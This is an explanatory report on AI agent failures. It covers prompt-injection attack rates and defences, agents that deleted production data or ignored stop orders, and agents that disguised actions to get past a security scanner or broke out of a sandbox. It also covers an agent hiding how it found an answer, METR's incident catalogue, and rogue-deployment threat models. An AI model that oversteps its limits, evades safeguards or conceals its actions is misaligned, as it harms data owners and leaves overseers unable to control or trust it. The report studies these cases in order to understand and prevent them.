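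Much of the disagreement is about what would count as a solution. Training has greatly reduced the number of attacks that work, which might be enough for an ordinary source of error, but attackers look for the failures that remain. If agents fail 0.1% of the time in practice as well as in tests, an attacker who sends one email to each of a thousand agents can expect about one success, and may not care which organisation it comes from. Attackers also get access to better models. Training could keep up if developers always trained their models against attackers as strong as those the models will meet, but nobody can guarantee that for a model that stays in use for a year.

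### Limiting the damage

Developers therefore add checks outside the model. Anthropic runs probes that look for planted instructions in what a tool returns. Claude Code also has a default mode in which a separate classifier can block a dangerous action before it happens. The probes reduced the number of scenarios that Shade broke from 31 to 18 for Fable 5.1 and from 27 to 11 for Opus 5, but an attacker could still break more than a quarter of the scenarios. In the screen-control test of Opus 4.6, the safeguards of the time reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%.

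Google's outer defences may help more. Gemini 3.6 Flash failed in 99 of 100 scenarios without them, and in 6 of 80 against a smaller version of the swarm attack with all of them switched on. However, the test with the defences also used a weaker attacker, fewer attempts and different scenarios, so the whole difference can't be attributed to them.

A check that doesn't depend on a model's judgement can last longer. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested chatbots against 500-round attack campaigns, with the attacker typing directly into the chat. The strongest defences that relied on the model held for about 250 rounds and then failed. A filter on the chatbot's output let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. This result probably overstates how well filters would protect agents, since recognising a known secret in a chatbot's output is easier than deciding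 whether an agent should send a particular contract to a particular person. A filter that examines one action at a time can also miss a harmful sequence such as a ransomware attack, in which listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine tasks.

More ambitious designs are meant to make the harmful action impossible even when the model is fooled. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes one of these, Microsoft's FIDES, which uses information-flow control. Such systems label each piece of data with its origin and who may see it. Anything the agent derives from that data inherits the labels, and ordinary code checks them against a fixed policy before each action. The policy could then bar an agent that had read a stranger's email from sending confidential files to outside addresses, however persuasive the email was.

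Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that keep untrusted text away from the decision about what to do next. For example, one model might plan the steps from the user's request alone. A second model, with no tools, would then read the emails and return a summary. A planted instruction could distort that summary but could not add a step that forwards the emails.

A strict design makes the agent less useful. A user who asks an agent to "do whatever Anna needs" wants Anna's email to determine the steps, but under a strict design the agent has to refuse or ask for approval each time. Companies may not accept that for long, particularly if their model's test scores look excellent.

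Restricting an agent's actions also does not prevent false answers. In *BrowseSafe++*, attackers who only wanted to change what Sonnet 5 told its user succeeded in 41% of tasks, compared with 8% when they needed it to change something in an application. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81% and 29%. A user who believes a planted answer may then send the payment or delete the file themselves, whatever the agent's permissions.

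## Why do agents destroy data when nobody is attacking them?

Agents also destroy data by accident, usually during routine work for the person who loses it. The Agent Incident Registry lists 92 failures that involved no attacker. A handful of deletions have become well known because the owner, the software company or both published an account, so readers can follow each case from the task to the recovery. The accounts are mostly consistent about what the agent did but differ on who was to blame, and they contain little reliable evidence of why the agent deleted the data.

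### Live data within reach of test work

Programmers normally separate production data, which customers depend on, from the copies they use for testing. In three of the cases, an agent working on a test version destroyed the production data.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app by describing it to Replit's agent. According to SaaStr, the test version and the live app shared one database, which Lemkin's team had not realised. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and repeated it eleven times in capital letters, but Replit had no way to enforce it. The agent reportedly got empty results from database queries and ran a command that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

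80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes the agent naming the command "db:push". Commands with names like this usually change a database's structure to match the code. Prisma, which makes a database tool with a similar command, warns that such commands delete any data that no longer fits. The agent may therefore have been trying to repair the database rather than empty it, but it was still breaking the freeze.

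The agent then told Lemkin that he could not recover the data. But The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes. Lemkin got his data back. SaaStr says that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. In *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, Nolan (2025) quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, who confirmed the deletion and said that it "should never be possible". Replit began giving each app separate databases for development and production. Its current documentation says that the agent's sessions connect to the development database.

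On April 24, 2026, an AI agent working in a test environment deleted production data at PocketOS, which sells booking software to car rental firms. The company's founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task when it came across credentials that did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It needed an access token, a string of characters that works like a password, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not realise it could do anything else. The agent used it to delete the production volume with a single request, in about nine seconds.

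Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website could undo the deletion within 48 hours. The agent used Railway's API, which lets programs send commands, so its deletion took effect immediately and also made the backups appear unavailable.

PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy of its data. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from its customers, who had no record of the bookings. Crane spent the day helping them reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway turned out to have separate off-site copies for disasters. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that PocketOS had its data back two days later.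 Both companies have confirmed the recovery, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026).

Crane wrote that every Railway token had unlimited power. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that Railway did not make the choice obvious to users. Both men had a stake in the argument, since Crane had already contacted lawyers and Abdelwahab was also promoting Railway's own tools for agents. Abdelwahab is probably right that Crane could have chosen a narrower token, but it might not have helped. The narrower tokens he describes limit which projects a program can reach, not what it can do there, so a token for managing the live app's domains might still have let the agent delete the app's data.

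A third case, from September 2026, rests on one developer's Reddit post, which is no longer online, so TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* says that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, "allegedly" deleted the developer's files. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had asked the agent to copy files from a program that analysed stock options, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven tasks went well. For the last one, the agent had to rebuild a test copy containing 614 Windows folders that were really links to the original files. During the clean-up, it followed the links and deleted about 55,550 files, including 48,218 originals, in 103 seconds. A French report, *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, attributes the damage to a clean-up script that the agent had written.

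The agent also deleted much of the developer's local data for Git, which stores earlier versions of files so that programmers can restore them. After the clean-up, Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the files' contents.

Tom's Hardware published two similar reports in August. *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* says that the model mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it. *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* says that Claude deleted the 700 GB directory during a test of safeguards against deletion, apparently after a mix-up between two variables.

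### Permissions inherited from a person

A coding agent usually runs under the account of the person who starts it. Because it uses that person's credentials, other systems let it do whatever the person may do, even if the task needs much less. Sometimes the agent also inherits the person's role in an approval process.

The best-known example is an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. According to GeekWire's summary of the original Financial Times report, which relied on four people familiar with the matter, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a live system. Kiro decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", and an AWS service in mainland China went down for 13 hours. Wang and colleagues add that Kiro's task was to fix a bug and that it had inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass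 a rule requiring two people to approve changes to production.

Amazon blames "user error", a misconfigured role, and says the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It says the affected service helps customers track their spending, that the interruption was in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the interruption. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Afterwards, it made peer review mandatory for production access. That is hard to reconcile with an existing two-person rule, unless the rule covered only some accounts or kinds of change.

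Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Amazon sells Kiro, and its employees may have had a grievance, since Gizmodo reports that the company had pressed them to use Kiro when many engineers preferred its competitors. The Financial Times also reported a second disruption. Amazon first called the claim that this disruption had affected AWS "entirely false" and then told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company.

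A similar dispute arose later. Fortune (2026) reports that internal Amazon documents, seen by other news organisations, had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that the reference was deleted before a meeting about them. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it. Without the logs, outsiders cannot tell whether deleting the reference corrected an error or hid a cause.

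### An instruction that disappeared

As director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, Summer Yue works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026, she connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on a Mac mini in her home. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox, and *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that it had worked there for weeks.

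A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation grows too long, the software around an agent may replace the older part with a summary, which is called compaction. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she says this made the agent lose her instruction to wait. The weeks of successful testing could not have revealed the problem because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

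The agent then began to delete emails in bulk. Yue's screenshot shows four messages she sent between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m. In the first she asked what the agent was doing, and in the last she ordered it in capital letters to stop. The agent carried on, and labelled one of its commands a "nuclear option" for trashing everything older than February 15 that was not on its list of emails to keep. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini.

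Compaction might explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it continued after Yue sent new orders to stop. The software may have held her messages back until the agent finished its current run, or the model may have received them and carried on. A better model would help only in the second case, because in the first the model would not have seen the messages in time. A button that ends the program would stop the agent in either case.

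Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman writes that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox, while Wang and colleagues write that it irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "tried to delete" them. All three accounts seem to be based on Yue's own posts. The command in the screenshot moved messages to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days, so the permanent loss may have been small.

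### Which links recur?

| Case | Task | What apparently led to the deletion | Access the agent used | Missing or failed check | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Help build an app, under a freeze | Empty query results | A database shared by the test and live versions | Software that enforced the freeze | Lemkin recovered the data |
| Kiro | Fix a bug | Rebuilding looked like the best repair | An engineer's elevated role | A second person's approval | Service returned after about 13 hours |
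| PocketOS | Routine work in a test environment | Credentials that did not match | A token meant for managing domains | Confirmation or delay in the API | Railway recovered the data in about two days |
| OpenClaw | Suggest emails to delete | Loss of the instruction to wait | Power to delete from the mailbox | Yue's approval | Unclear |
| Claude Code (one developer's report) | Repair and test copies of files | A clean-up script that followed links | The developer's original files | A check on where the links led | Unclear |

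In all five cases, the agent could destroy something its task did not require it to touch, and no working check outside the model prevented it from doing so. The lack of working checks is partly a selection effect, though, because a deletion that a safeguard stopped would rarely have become news.

The reasons for deleting vary more. Replit's agent, Kiro and the Cursor agent all seem to have run into a technical problem and used a destructive command to get past it. Wiping and rebuilding a system is often a sensible repair in a test environment, where the data has no value. An agent that has learned this method can do great harm if it mistakes a live system for a test one, or never considers the difference. In the OpenClaw and Claude Code cases, deletion was already part of the task, but the agent deleted too early or deleted the wrong files.

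Confusion between test and live systems also contributed directly to the Replit, PocketOS and Claude Code deletions. In Yue's case, the agent's success on a test inbox made her too confident in it, which she called a "rookie mistake".

Recovery depended on copies that the agent could not reach. Railway's off-site backups survived, but the backups visible to Crane disappeared with his data. Claude Code destroyed the stored versions that might have restored the developer's files. Wang and colleagues describe another case, in which Google's coding agent Antigravity tried to clear one project's cache but deleted an entire drive partition. Its command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

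### Why irreversible actions matter so much

Agents make many small mistakes, and most of them are harmless because the agent or its user can correct them. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that a system with 95% accuracy on single steps "becomes chaotic" over 20 steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all 20 without an error is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

so almost two runs in three would contain at least one mistake. A programmer can live with that rate when a mistake means a failed test that the agent then repairs. It is intolerable if a single mistake can remove the only copy of a company's bookings.

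Whether a deletion is reversible often depends on the service rather than on the agent. At Railway, a deletion made on the website could be reversed for 48 hours, while the same deletion made through the API took effect immediately. The company has since added the 48-hour delay to API deletions and now also delays deleting backups.

Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. A message to the owner's phone would qualify. Another of his suggestions, typing the name of the volume, probably wouldn't, since an agent can do that too. Confirmations also cause trouble for automated programs that use the same API, because nobody is present to answer. Delaying the deletion lets those programs keep working, and it protects the data even if neither the model nor its user notices the danger at the time.

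But a delay protects only what the service can restore, so it would not have given AWS customers back the hours when they could not use the service. Wang and colleagues also describe an agent that removed another member from a waiting list while exploring a booking system. When asked to undo this, the agent reported that it could not restore the person's place.

### Are these ordinary engineering faults?

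Amazon's argument that any tool could have caused its outage also applies to several of the other cases. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer had deleted the wrong production volume with the same API request. *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), the customer's post on Railway's support forum, describes an attempt to fix a conflict between two volumes and does not mention an agent. A Railway employee replied in a duplicate thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), that such deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website. Railway therefore had a clear warning of this danger before Crane lost his data.

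Prisma describes a similar history with its own product. Older versions suggested resetting the database whenever it was in a state the tool could not manage. People followed the suggestion and lost their data, and later their agents followed it with the same result. Separate databases, narrow credentials and backups stored elsewhere are long-established precautions against such accidents, and people can use them without knowing anything about AI.

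The strongest objection is that some of these agents had been told not to act, whereas an ordinary script has no instructions to disregard. But the instructions failed in different ways.

Lemkin's case comes closest to an agent simply disregarding an order. He had repeated the freeze many times, and the agent was still changing things. Yue's agent may no longer have had her instruction when it started deleting, although it then did not respond to new ones. Claude Code had orders to leave the original files alone and, by the developer's account, broke them because its script did not recognise links, a mistake a human programmer could also have made. Crane says that the Cursor agent broke explicit safety rules, but the main rule the agent quoted prohibited destructive Git commands. The purpose of that rule plainly covered deleting a Railway volume, although its wording did not, since the deletion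 was not a Git command. No public account mentions an order that Kiro disobeyed.

Even where no agent disobeyed an order, the engineering explanation covers why a destructive command succeeded but not why the agent issued it. Gizmodo makes this point about the AWS outage, conceding that a person could have made the same error but noting that no person did. The PocketOS case shows the gap more clearly. A conventional program with a fixed list of commands would have stopped at the mismatched credentials and returned an error. The agent instead searched the disk for a token and used it for a purpose its owner had never intended. Railway had designed its API for programs whose developers knew in advance what each request would do, and Abdelwahab accepts that agents have strained this assumption.

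Replit's database design and its agent's behaviour were both necessary for the harm to Lemkin's data. With separate databases, the agent could have broken the freeze without touching the live data. The data would also have survived on the shared database if the agent had respected the freeze. Both factors seem to have been necessary in the PocketOS case too. Calling these cases engineering faults identifies the most dependable remedy but leaves out the agents' behaviour as a cause.

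Engineering controls can also fail. Crane cites a December 2025 incident with Cursor's Plan Mode, which is supposed to restrict the agent to reading until the user approves a plan. A user told the agent not to run anything, and the agent acknowledged the order and then ran more commands. A Cursor employee attributed this to a critical bug in how the software enforced the mode. Even so, developers can find and fix such a bug, whereas nobody can tell from reading an instruction in a prompt whether a model will follow it next time.

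### What is an agent's confession worth?

Several of these agents produced dramatic explanations afterwards, which made the stories famous. Crane presented his agent's reply as a confession and wrote that it was not speculation but "the agent on the record, in writing". There are good reasons to doubt such statements, which, if reliable, would settle whether an agent had misunderstood its situation or knowingly exceeded its limits.

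When a user asks an agent why it deleted data, the model bases its answer on the conversation so far, including the commands, their results and the wording of the question. Unless the software kept the reasoning the model wrote before it acted, the conversation contains no record of its reasons. The model can still produce a plausible explanation, but a different model given the same transcript could probably write an equally convincing one.

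Replit's agent gave conflicting accounts of the deletion. According to 80 Level, it first told Lemkin that something seemed to have cleared the data since he last logged in, and later that it had "panicked" and run the command itself. Its fuller admission came in response to a leading question. Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin asked whether the agent had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze, and that it agreed and listed its violations. The agent was also wrong about whether Lemkin could recover the data. He later told Nolan that he should have challenged what it told him about the deletion.

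The agent's first denial may have been an attempt at concealment, as SaaStr treats it, or the agent may have found an empty database and guessed at the reason without connecting it to its own earlier command. The claim that it acted after seeing empty queries also seems to come from the agent, so the obstacle in the Replit case is less certain than the deletion, which Masad confirmed.

Yue says that her agent lost the instruction to wait during compaction. Yet Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails* describes screenshots in which the agent admitted violating her instructions and apologised. If she is right, the agent may have learned of the instruction again only when she complained. It would then have been correct that it had broken a rule, but its apology would not show that it knew the rule when it acted.

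An agent's claims about events are easier to check than its claims about motives. The Cursor agent wrote in its confession that nobody had asked for a deletion and that it had not read Railway's documentation. Anyone with the logs can check both statements. It also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. If that is true, the agent misjudged what the command would affect, but an agent that had never considered the question could have written the same sentence afterwards. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised readers to be cautious about the story because some of the details came from the chatbot itself.

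Reports of events can still be very useful, whether or not the agent understands its own motives. After the September deletion, Claude Code told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something, as the headline of Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026) also reports. A quick warning like this lets the user halt other work before it overwrites files that might be recoverable.

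Better evidence about causes has to come from logs recorded before and during the deletion, or from experiments. To check Yue's diagnosis, a researcher could run the same agent many times on a large artificial inbox. After each compaction in half of the runs, the researcher would restore the instruction to wait. If the agent waited in those runs but deleted emails in the others, that would strongly support Yue's explanation. If it deleted emails just as often in both, the lost instruction was probably not the cause, whatever the agent said in its apology.

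## When do agents knowingly go beyond what they were asked to do?

Some agents have written down, before or while they acted, that they were bypassing a limit. These records are better evidence of what an agent knew than an apology it writes afterwards. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) defines overreach by how far an agent knowingly went beyond the scope and boundaries its user intended. The word "knowingly" excludes mistakes, such as deleting a live database that the agent took for a test copy. Mistakes and knowing overreach are often hard to tell apart in practice, and some critics doubt that "knowingly" applies to language models at all.

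### What would show that an agent knew?

An accident and a knowing act can happen in the same run. Anthropic describes such a case in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it shared only with selected users. An early version had to estimate a quantity without reading certain database records, which contained the answer. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted that figure without disclosing where it came from, and reasoned in writing about how to avoid looking suspiciously precise. (The card's summary of what seems to be the same episode differs slightly, and has the model trying to solve the problem independently after seeing the answer.)

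Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity for "features", patterns that tend to be active when a model processes a particular concept. It found no worrying features during the search, but features associated with cheating became strongly active once the answer appeared. So the model probably found the answer by accident, but it used the answer deliberately. Few cases are this clear, because investigators seldom have an explicit rule, written reasoning and internal measurements that all support the same conclusion.

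An agent's written reasoning alone can be fairly convincing evidence that it knew it was going beyond its task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, that had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. While working on a problem, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private, and tried to retrieve them. A security scanner blocked the attempt, so the model disguised what it was doing and tried again. It told its user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

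Another case with the same model is harder to classify. The model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's instructions asked for submissions on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, which might have been an honest error about which took priority. But its software environment was designed to block outside access, and the model spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions. The conflicting instructions explain why it tried to publish on GitHub, but not why it kept trying after it was blocked. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record submissions cite it.

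OpenAI paused access to the model after incidents like these. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training the model to remember them kept it within bounds for longer. Some agents that seem to overreach on long tasks have therefore probably forgotten their instructions, as Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent may have.

Broad counts of agents exceeding their authority usually combine cases where the agent knew it was doing so with cases where it didn't. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found agents acting outside their authority in 19.2% of several thousand test runs. That figure presumably could include runs in which the agent misunderstood its authority. Wang and colleagues define boundary violations, their most common failure at high autonomy,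 by what users understood they had delegated, so these also include cases where the agent didn't know it was exceeding its authority.

### METR's catalogue of 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is an attempt to collect only the deliberate cases. It contains 44 incidents in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention, and leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

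| Source | Incidents | How METR chose them |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own tests of what models can do | 18 | The most interesting cases of cheating, after a quick review; METR found more than 100 solutions that cheated |
| Public documents | 24 | An AI agent searched for them, and METR kept every incident with enough detail |
| Companies taking part in METR's risk assessment | 2 | The companies shared them anonymously |

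Of the 24 public incidents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, including 13 from the card for Mythos Preview. The other three come from an OpenAI blog post. Almost half of the catalogue therefore depends on what Anthropic chose to publish.

The Mythos Preview card describes incidents of this kind. In one test, a simulated user asked an early version to break out of a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did both, reaching the researcher by email. It also posted details of its method on several obscure public websites, apparently to demonstrate its success, though nobody had asked it to. In another incident, a researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation that was no longer useful. The model shut down all similar evaluations, including those of other users, despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic calls this behaviour reckless,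 but says that it doesn't generally mean the word to imply anything about the model's internal reasoning. An agent can ignore a warning because it disregards the risk or because it doesn't understand what its command will do.

METR grades each incident separately for overreach and for deception, meaning the steps an agent took to avoid detection or conceal its actions. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. The tiers run from staying within the bounds of the task to resisting an active investigation or a shutdown attempt. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranks the incidents in each tier. An incident gets a higher overreach score if a person would have found the same feat more difficult, and a higher deception score if the deception would have been harder to detect reliably.

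Using Opus 4.7 as the grader is a drawback because seven of the incidents come from its own system card. The scoring rule may be a bigger problem, because if two agents disregard the same limit equally plainly, the one that does something more difficult gets a higher overreach score. The scores are therefore a better measure of how dangerous the behaviour could be than of how clearly the agent knew it was out of bounds. Many of the public descriptions are also short, which METR admits makes them harder to grade.

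In 25 of the 44 incidents, METR found both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its transcripts or other logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident. That conclusion covers only the known cases, since an agent that erased its records would be unlikely to appear in a catalogue compiled from them. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or notice. In July 2026, agents involved in an intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face tried to tamper with logs, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

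METR compiled the 44 incidents by June 2026 and said it would add new ones. The figure was still 44 in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, written after the July intrusion. Incidents have become public faster than METR has added them. OpenAI described its long-running model in July and disclosed six more incidents in September under a new reporting framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Later that month, Parekh (2026, *AI*) quoted an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes. Many of those may prove trivial, but 44 is clearly not a full count.

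Anthropic gives figures closer to a rate, based on automated monitoring of its internal use. The monitoring detected attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses. It detected clear cover-ups by early versions of Mythos Preview in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, and none by the final version. These rates are far below 19.2%, probably in part because agents seldom run into limits during ordinary work. Anthropic warns that cover-ups may be more frequent in settings where it is more obvious to the model that one is possible. The monitoring may also have missed some attempts, since none of the workarounds it detected was subtle. Even at these low rates, Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with early versions.

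### Means, motive and opportunity

METR first collected the incidents as evidence for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a wider assessment of AI agents inside the companies that develop them. The report considers whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored them.

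METR divides the problem into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions the agents could carry out. METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. Motive is whether agents might attempt something harmful. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overreached to finish the task or appear to finish it. Opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed against the companies' safeguards, which caught many harmful actions but varied in quality.

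METR concluded that agents in early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down.

The evidence about motive is the least direct part of the argument. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. Anthropic was fairly confident that early versions of Mythos Preview had used unwanted means to complete their users' tasks rather than to pursue a hidden goal. But an agent might start a small rogue deployment just to get its work done. In rare cases, early versions of Mythos Preview started other agents with looser permissions than the user probably intended, which is a modest step in that direction. Keeping such agents running against the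 owner's wishes after the task ended would take a stronger motive than any seen in these incidents.

METR is unusually frank about the limits of its exercise. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information. They could also redact or anonymise details, and METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, so some supporting details were removed without a note. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It says its need for good working relationships influenced these choices. METR stands by its conclusions, but the arrangement probably favoured the companies a little, and readers can't tell which of the four had the more serious problems.

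The assessment also covers only agents in use between February 16 and March 16, 2026. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026.

### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

In February 2026, an agent built on OpenClaw harmed Scott Shambaugh, who had never used it. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes him explaining that coding agents had caused a surge of poor submissions, so the project had begun to require that any new code involve a human who understood the changes.

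Using an account named MJ Rathbun, the agent proposed a small performance improvement, and Shambaugh closed the request as a matter of routine. The agent responded with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh calls the roughly 1,100-word post defamatory. The agent later published an apology.

Its operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, from Shambaugh's own blog, reproduces the operator's statement. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog frequently about its work, and thought of the project as a "social experiment". When the agent reported comments from other people, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. (One sentence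 of the denial actually reads "I did tell it what to say", presumably because a "not" is missing.)

The agent's personality came from a text file that included the description "scientific programming God" and an instruction not to stand down when it was right. The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when some of the combative lines had appeared. Shambaugh points out that the file contains none of the elaborate tricks people normally use to get around a model's safety training.

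He estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. His best evidence is the account's GitHub activity, which The Shamblog describes as one continuous 59-hour stretch, with the attack eight hours in. This makes it very likely that software was running the account, but the operator could still have sent it an instruction during those hours. No logs of the agent's activity outside GitHub are public, and nobody has verified the operator's statement. The AI Incident Database lists *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) among its reports on the incident, and the title of its entry includes the word "allegedly".

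Even if the agent acted alone, it is unclear whether this was overreach. The operator had asked it to blog and to answer critics without checking first. The only real rule in its file was not to be "an asshole" or leak private information; everything else was "fair game". The post arguably broke that rule, but without the agent's reasoning, nobody can tell whether it noticed the conflict. The case is better evidence of what can happen when an operator gives an agent a vague task and a public platform and doesn't review what it publishes.

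### Does "knowingly" read too much into generated text?

Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects to the related word "rogue" as an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good headlines but obscures important issues. The word has nevertheless spread beyond headlines. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified at a U.S. Senate hearing titled "Rogue AI" (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

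The objection to "knowingly" is more serious, because METR's definition of overreach depends on it. Language models learn from text in which people scheme and make excuses, so a model may write that it must avoid suspicion because the sentence fits the story so far. A commenter on Shambaugh's blog quotes a friend who calls the models "simple, reactive mimicry programs". The same dramatic wording may also mislead a second model that grades the transcript.

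Internal measurements partly answer this objection because they don't rely on the model's own words. Anthropic reports that a later model, Mythos 5, is aware that its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. But researchers infer this awareness by interpreting internal patterns that they labelled themselves. A pattern associated with security risks might also be active during legitimate security work.

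Experiments that change a model's internal activity are stronger evidence. Anthropic studied an episode in which a user asked Mythos Preview to submit signed code, and the model went looking for credentials it did not have. When researchers strongly amplified a feature associated with unsafe code, the model tended to stop and refuse. When they suppressed the feature, the model also searched less, but because it tried ordinary methods instead. The feature therefore influenced the model's behavior and was not just a by-product of the text. This is some evidence that the model represented the risk, though not that it thought about the risk as a person would.

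Anthropic also tested how much of the behaviour comes from imitating text. Its researchers cut off transcripts just before a bad action, then let two versions of the model continue them. One had been trained only to predict text, and the other had been trained further to act as an assistant. The text predictor already showed many of the behaviours. Cheating on tasks and overeager actions became more common after the further training, while deception and destructive actions became slightly less common. Mimicry may explain part of the behaviour, but the further training seems to have strengthened the tendency to bend rules to finish a task. The comparison isn't clean, because the assistant had written the transcripts and may already have steered them towards misconduct.

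"Knowingly" can mean that an agent knows it is circumventing a check, or that it also knows that doing so is wrong. In another case, a safety check blocked Mythos Preview from writing a script with a dangerous permission. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then planned a way round it. Features associated with evasion and policy violations were active as it did so. But a tool that translates internal activity into words indicated that the model regarded its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the model had registered that it was circumventing the check, but not necessarily that this was wrong.

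For a threat model, it is usually enough that the agent registered the limit and acted on that information. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, about an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, notes that agents can cause damage without an independent agenda. But what the agent registered affects the remedy. If an agent loses track of a rule, its developer can repeat the rule or train the model to remember it. If the agent has the rule in view and works around it, repeating the rule is unlikely to be enough, and the developer needs different training or a barrier that the agent can't get round. In the permissions case, the model wrote a clean script only after the safety check had blocked the workaround too.

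## What happened when agents under test attacked real organisations?

In July 2026, agents that worked around limits in this way did serious damage outside the company running them. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Later that month, an agent under test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. OpenAI and AISI had each supplied practice targets to measure hacking skill, and neither had asked the agents to attack real ones.

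### Two months of warnings

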